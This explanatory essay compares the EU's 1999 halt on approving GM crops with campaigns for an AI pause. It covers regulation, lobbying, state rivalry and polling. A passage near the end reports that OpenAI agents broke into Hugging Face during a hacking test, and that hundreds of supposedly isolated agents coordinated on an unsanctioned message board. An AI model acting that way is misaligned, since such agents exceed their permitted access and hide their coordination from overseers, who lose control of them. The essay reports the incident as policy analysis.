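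Legislators have now relaxed this. Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis (changing a plant's existing DNA at a chosen site) or cisgenesis (adding genes from plants it could already breed with). Plants in its first category have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once a public authority verifies this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Plants in the second category have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

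According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but does not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, the existing GMO rules still govern all these plants. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules on how companies prove that a plant belongs in the first category, and it was still gathering evidence for them in September 2026.

The reform does little for the products that the moratorium held up. Transgenic plants, which carry genes from unrelated species, stay under the old law. Parliament also insisted on keeping herbicide-tolerant plants and plants that produce insecticides out of the category with lighter rules, according to a press release reproduced in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. These two traits dominate GM farming worldwide. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier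 and Pezzotti, 2026) lists such exclusions among the reform's limitations, along with unresolved concerns over patents and organic farming, and the lack of a similar route for edited animals and microbes.

### What Europe avoided and what it gave up

Major scientific bodies agree that the GM foods on the market are as safe to eat as their conventional counterparts. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no substantiated evidence that these foods posed greater risks to human health. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from 25 years of EU-funded research. The halt therefore probably did not protect many Europeans from harmful food. However, governments had less evidence in 1999, and the consensus covers only products that regulators had assessed, not every possible GMO.

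The environmental evidence is more mixed. *Environmental impacts of genetically modified crops* (Noack et al., 2024) finds that the main effects come from changes in how people farm. Insect-resistant crops have generally let farmers spray less insecticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops have encouraged heavy use of a few weedkillers, to which weeds have evolved resistance. Higher yields can spare land from farming, but a more profitable crop can also give farmers a reason to clear forest. The balance depends on the crop and the place, so no single figure can show whether Europe's countryside is better or worse off.

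In large British field trials whose results were published in 2003, researchers found fewer weeds and less food for wildlife in fields of herbicide-tolerant beet and spring oilseed rape than in conventional ones. They found the reverse for maize. Keeping out the herbicide-tolerant beet and rape probably did some good.

European farmers also lost potential gains. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. Europe would probably have gained less, because the gains in yield and profit were larger in developing countries, and the National Academies found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster than before.

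Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) calculated that if the EU had adopted GM crops as widely as the United States, it would have avoided emissions equal to 7.5% of its agricultural emissions. Two of the three authors worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for agricultural technology, so this is best read as an advocacy estimate. Most of the reduction also depends on the assumption that higher European yields would have prevented land clearing elsewhere.

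Trade losses are easier to measure. Disdier and Fontagné (2009) estimated what the complainants would otherwise have exported, using a gravity equation, a standard model that predicts trade between two economies from their sizes and the distance between them. They found that the moratorium, the product delays and the bans in Germany, Italy and Greece had all reduced exports of the affected products to the EU. The often-quoted loss of $300 million a year for American maize growers is an industry estimate, although official export figures show a fall of about that size. Neither figure measures the cost to the world, because European buyers could turn to other suppliers, who gained the sales.

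The costs could have been much larger if Europe's example had kept GM crops out of poorer countries, as the United States feared. Some governments restricted the crops, but farmers in many other countries planted them. By 2006, developing countries had more than 40% of the world's GM crop area, and India's GM area had tripled in a year, mostly through insect-resistant cotton.

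## The argument from the GMO halt to an AI pause

People arguing for an AI pause rarely rely on GM crops alone, and usually cite them alongside other technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists GM food, nuclear energy, fracking and human cloning among economically valuable technologies that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Grace wants to show that people commonly hold back technologies, and guesses that the economic forces behind new technologies are weaker than people assume. The argument doesn't require the caution to have been wise, and Grace allows that some of it was "probably-excessive".

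AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, also has a longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. The group has investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists "GMOs, in some countries" among the plausible cases it has not investigated. The entry fits awkwardly, because the list is for cases where someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. The seed companies had that incentive and never stopped applying, but governments with much less to gain blocked them.

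Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review of research in the field, mentions GM crops or their regulation in several places. One entry lists the moratorium as a success for activism that followed trigger events, and another gives GMO rules as an example of "regulatory backlash and path dependency". Maas catalogues possible lessons without arguing for any of them.

PauseAI, the best-known group campaigning for a pause, relies on other precedents. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs), biological and chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation, along with a UN declaration on human cloning, but not GM crops. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for international limits on AI, draws on much the same history. This makes sense for groups that want a treaty, since the GMO halt involved none. The GM case is instead an example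 of governments holding up a profitable consumer technology without a disaster to prompt them.

Harrison's 2023 study makes the fullest argument from it. Harrison asked whether protest could bring about a pause in the United States alone within about five years, and concluded that it was possible but would be hard, mainly because no party in power wanted one. Harrison was also less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history of GM crops. The argument can be set out like this:

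1. GM crops were lucrative, and a powerful industry defended them.
2. Public pressure halted their approval in the EU anyway, without a warning shot (an incident in which a technology causes, or shows it could cause, serious harm short of catastrophe).
3. AI resembles GM crops in the respects that mattered.
4. So public pressure could bring about an AI pause, even before AI has done serious harm.

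The second premise is partly right. Campaigners contributed to the halt, but much of their influence came from briefing regulators, and they worked within a procedure that a minority of governments could block. The third premise therefore has to cover both public opinion and the process that turned opposition into a halt.

### How the two industries compare

According to Harrison, the young GM seed industry grew from about $75 million in worldwide sales in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto alone had a market value of more than $25 billion.

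| Measure | GM crops | AI and technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | $2.3 billion of seed sales (1999) | More than $300 billion of bonds from the largest cloud companies (2026) |
| Lobbying in the United States | More than $140 million (1998 to 2003) | $957 million (2023, not only on AI) |
| Persuasion in Europe | $5 million for one Monsanto advertising campaign (1998) | More than €97 million a year in lobbying (2023 estimate, not only on AI) |

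The bond figure comes from *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026). The cloud companies are borrowing more than a hundred times as much in a year as farmers spent on GM seed in 1999, or well over fifty times as much after inflation. The comparison is inexact because borrowing is not revenue and some of the money may pay for things other than AI.

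Harrison argued in 2023 that companies' lobbying spending matters, not their wealth, and doubted that AI lobbying exceeded what biotech companies once spent. The figures don't support this doubt very well. The $140 million for biotech averages about $23 million a year, while Harrison put technology companies' American lobbying at $70 million in 2021. A reader of Harrison's companion post on other technologies gave a much larger figure, $957 million. Neither technology figure isolates AI, so they can't settle the comparison.

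A more basic problem is that the biotech companies spent that $140 million in the United States, where they won, so the figure does not measure the lobby that European campaigners beat. The only European sum Harrison gives for the GM industry is Monsanto's $5 million campaign. The first premise is true, but defeating this industry in Europe is only weak evidence that anyone could defeat a far richer one in its home country.

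Treaty precedents have a similar weakness. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher estimates that the CFC market was worth around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase the chemicals out.

### A halt on sales and a halt on development

The EU kept new GM products out of its own market, while companies continued to develop and sell them elsewhere. An AI pause would have to stop the training of more capable systems, because its supporters fear what such systems could do, wherever their developers are based. The closest AI equivalent of the GMO halt would be a European refusal to allow the sale of new models, but American and Chinese companies could still train them.

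Closing a market can discourage development too. European field trials of GM crops declined steeply during the moratorium, but this reduced research only in Europe, not worldwide. Harrison proposes targeting the United States, where most of the leading developers are, so that a halt would apply to the training itself. That would avoid the problem, but it differs from what happened with GM crops, when the American government opposed the moratorium and took the EU to the WTO.

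The EU stopped approving GM crops after farmers and shoppers had some experience of them. Another reader of Harrison's companion post objected that refusing a sufficiently advanced AI after its first use might be too late. Harrison agreed that restraint would have to come before deployment.

A local halt on AI development may do little to delay dangerous capabilities, as a recent example from industry shows. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's rivals had not stopped, and the AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

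### AI has no approval procedure to stall

Opponents of GM crops benefited from prior authorisation, but neither EU law nor American federal law requires it for AI training. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market, but training continues if officials do nothing.

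The AI Act also gives national governments less room to obstruct. As Harrison noted, member states generally can't impose stricter rules of their own on these models, so a few governments could not do what Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg did in 1999.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. *The mirage of AI deregulation* (Nelson, 2026) quotes President Trump's complaint about "50 States" being involved in "RULES and the APPROVAL PROCESS". Multiple points of entry into policymaking helped GM opponents in Europe, and this policy would remove such points in the United States.

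Advocates of a pause could campaign for an approval law first, but they would need a majority to pass it. GM opponents already had such a law, passed in 1990, and needed only enough votes to block applications. Low public interest is a much bigger obstacle to passing a major law against a governing party's wishes than it was to stalling a maize application.

Data centres may come closest to being an exception. A company usually needs local permission to build one, so a refusal or a long delay does stop the project. They also give opponents somewhere to gather, as GM fields did in the Sentience Institute's account of the GM controversy. But a company refused permission in one town can build in another, and people campaigning against noise or electricity use have no particular reason to care how capable the next model is.

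### Pressure from shops and users

European supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost. Harrison doubts that a consumer campaign could stop AI development in the same way. AI companies were losing money in 2023 and building for the long term, and they gave many products away. AI had also spread through so many other products that a boycott would be hard to organise.

Ownership is another difference. The big retailers had no stake in Monsanto, but the companies that distribute AI often own or invest in its developers. Google owns DeepMind, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so any limits they placed on AI would also restrict their own investments.

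Public and employee pressure has changed technology companies' behaviour on narrower questions. In 2018, after 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Harrison treats this as evidence that campaigns could win safety policies, though not a halt. Unlike the supermarkets, AI companies that want to slow down together also face a legal difficulty. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI developers, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

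Users also have more to lose from an AI pause than consumers had from the GMO halt. Seed companies designed GM traits mainly for farmers, and The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* observes that the crops have not noticeably changed how most Americans shop, cook or eat. People choose to use AI, however. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year.

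Harrison replies that a pause on training future models would leave people with the ones they already have. Polling in 2023 also found that frequent users of AI tools were more worried about AI than other people. This is a good reply to the claim that voters would revolt as soon as a pause began. It is weaker for a pause of several years, because companies and patients would be waiting for improvements they had come to expect, and Europeans were always much more tolerant of genetic engineering when it produced medicines.

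### Rivalry between states

Many officials see AI as a contest between the United States and China, while GM crops, as Harrison concedes, had little geopolitical importance. Harrison replies that American control over the hardware needed to train advanced models could make a temporary pause by the United States alone feasible.

PauseAI identifies three companies that each dominate a stage of the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Nvidia, which is American, designs the chips. TSMC, which is Taiwanese, manufactures them, and ASML, which is Dutch, builds the machines used to make them. The United States would therefore need its allies' help to keep the hardware from everyone else. Controlling chips would also help only to enforce a pause, not give an American government a reason to want one.

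PauseAI's own position on a unilateral pause has shifted. Its feasibility page argued that a ban in the United States, or even just California, could be enough because China was "pretty far behind", though by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. PauseAI (2024) still urged individual countries to act at once, but said no country would accept a long disadvantage unless others paused too. In 2026 two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, described the demand as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause", in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

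They think talk of a race is partly self-fulfilling, and note that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk. They also mention reports of a planned $295 billion Chinese data centre network. Whichever evidence is the better guide, the GMO halt offers little precedent for getting rival powers to agree, because Europe never needed its competitors to stop.

### What has changed since 2023

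Harrison had already listed public concern among the reasons for optimism. In the 2023 polls, between 51% and 69% of Americans supported some kind of pause, although fewer than one in 200 named AI as the most important political issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a pause, so these polls can't show whether support for one has grown. They do show that concern has lasted and that it extends across both parties.

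The situation has changed more clearly on warning shots. Harrison chose GM crops as the precedent partly because nuclear power and CFCs had each had a warning shot and AI had not. Then in July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California is now suing the company over it (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

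Campaigners for an AI pause no longer need to show that the public will mobilise over a technology that has caused no alarming incident of its own. This makes a pause easier to argue for, but it also makes the GM comparison less useful. Nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident may now be the better comparison. GM opponents were also very lucky with their trigger events, since they did nothing to cause mad cow disease or the cloning of Dolly.

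Harrison's main obstacle, the lack of political allies, has eased only partly. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Leaders of AI companies have also asked for restraints on their industry, which Monsanto's management never did. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amodei's November essay went further and proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

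But Amodei opposes a general pause, and company leaders do not have a government's powers. Advocates of a pause now have more supporters in the industry than GM opponents ever did, but fewer in government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*). In Europe, da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at a conference in February but asked for more public support. In 1999, the French and German Greens were in government.

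Harrison was also sceptical of an alliance with groups that focus on AI's existing harms, several of which dismissed talk of extinction. One such group, Pull the Plug, helped to organise a march in London in February 2026, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two sides turned out in equal numbers. About 300 people took part, and PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. Harrison's research suggests that small protests can still attract useful coverage, so the turnout matters less than whether any government is looking for a reason to act.

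### The halt as a mistake to avoid

Others draw the opposite lesson from the same history. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, a paper subtitled *A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, opens by describing a technology that promises longer lives and less poverty, has long been a villain of science fiction, and leads some commentators to warn of planet-wide catastrophe. This description would fit AI almost as well as GM crops. The opening also describes products that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, which fits AI less well because many of the people raising the alarm about AI build it.

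A commenter on Harrison's study complained that it left out the most important fact about the episode, that Europe had over-regulated GM crops and nearly everyone with technical knowledge thought so. Harrison agreed about the over-regulation. The study examined whether protest could achieve a pause and set aside whether a pause was desirable.

That separation is legitimate because a tactic can work whether or not its cause is right. Someone who regrets the GMO halt can still learn from how campaigners produced it. When another reader suggested counting how often protest movements had turned out to be right, Harrison doubted that GM protesters were the right comparison for a movement that includes AI researchers, and thought the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, might be closer.

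If public pressure can stop a technology that experts consider safe, the success of that pressure is no evidence that it targets the right thing. One of Harrison's critics wanted dangerous AI systems stopped everywhere but plenty of narrow AI left alone, and worried that politicians responding only to public dislike would not distinguish between them. The EU's GMO rules had a similar flaw, because they covered gene-edited plants that ordinary breeding could have produced.

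*AI is Like…*, Maas's review of the metaphors people use for AI, describes how laws often regulate a technical feature as a proxy for the harm they are meant to prevent, and how that feature can stop matching the harm as the technology changes. Pause proposals face the same problem. In October 2024 PauseAI wanted to stop the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. Developers have since trained many such systems, so a pause today would need a different threshold, and someone would have to keep it up to date.
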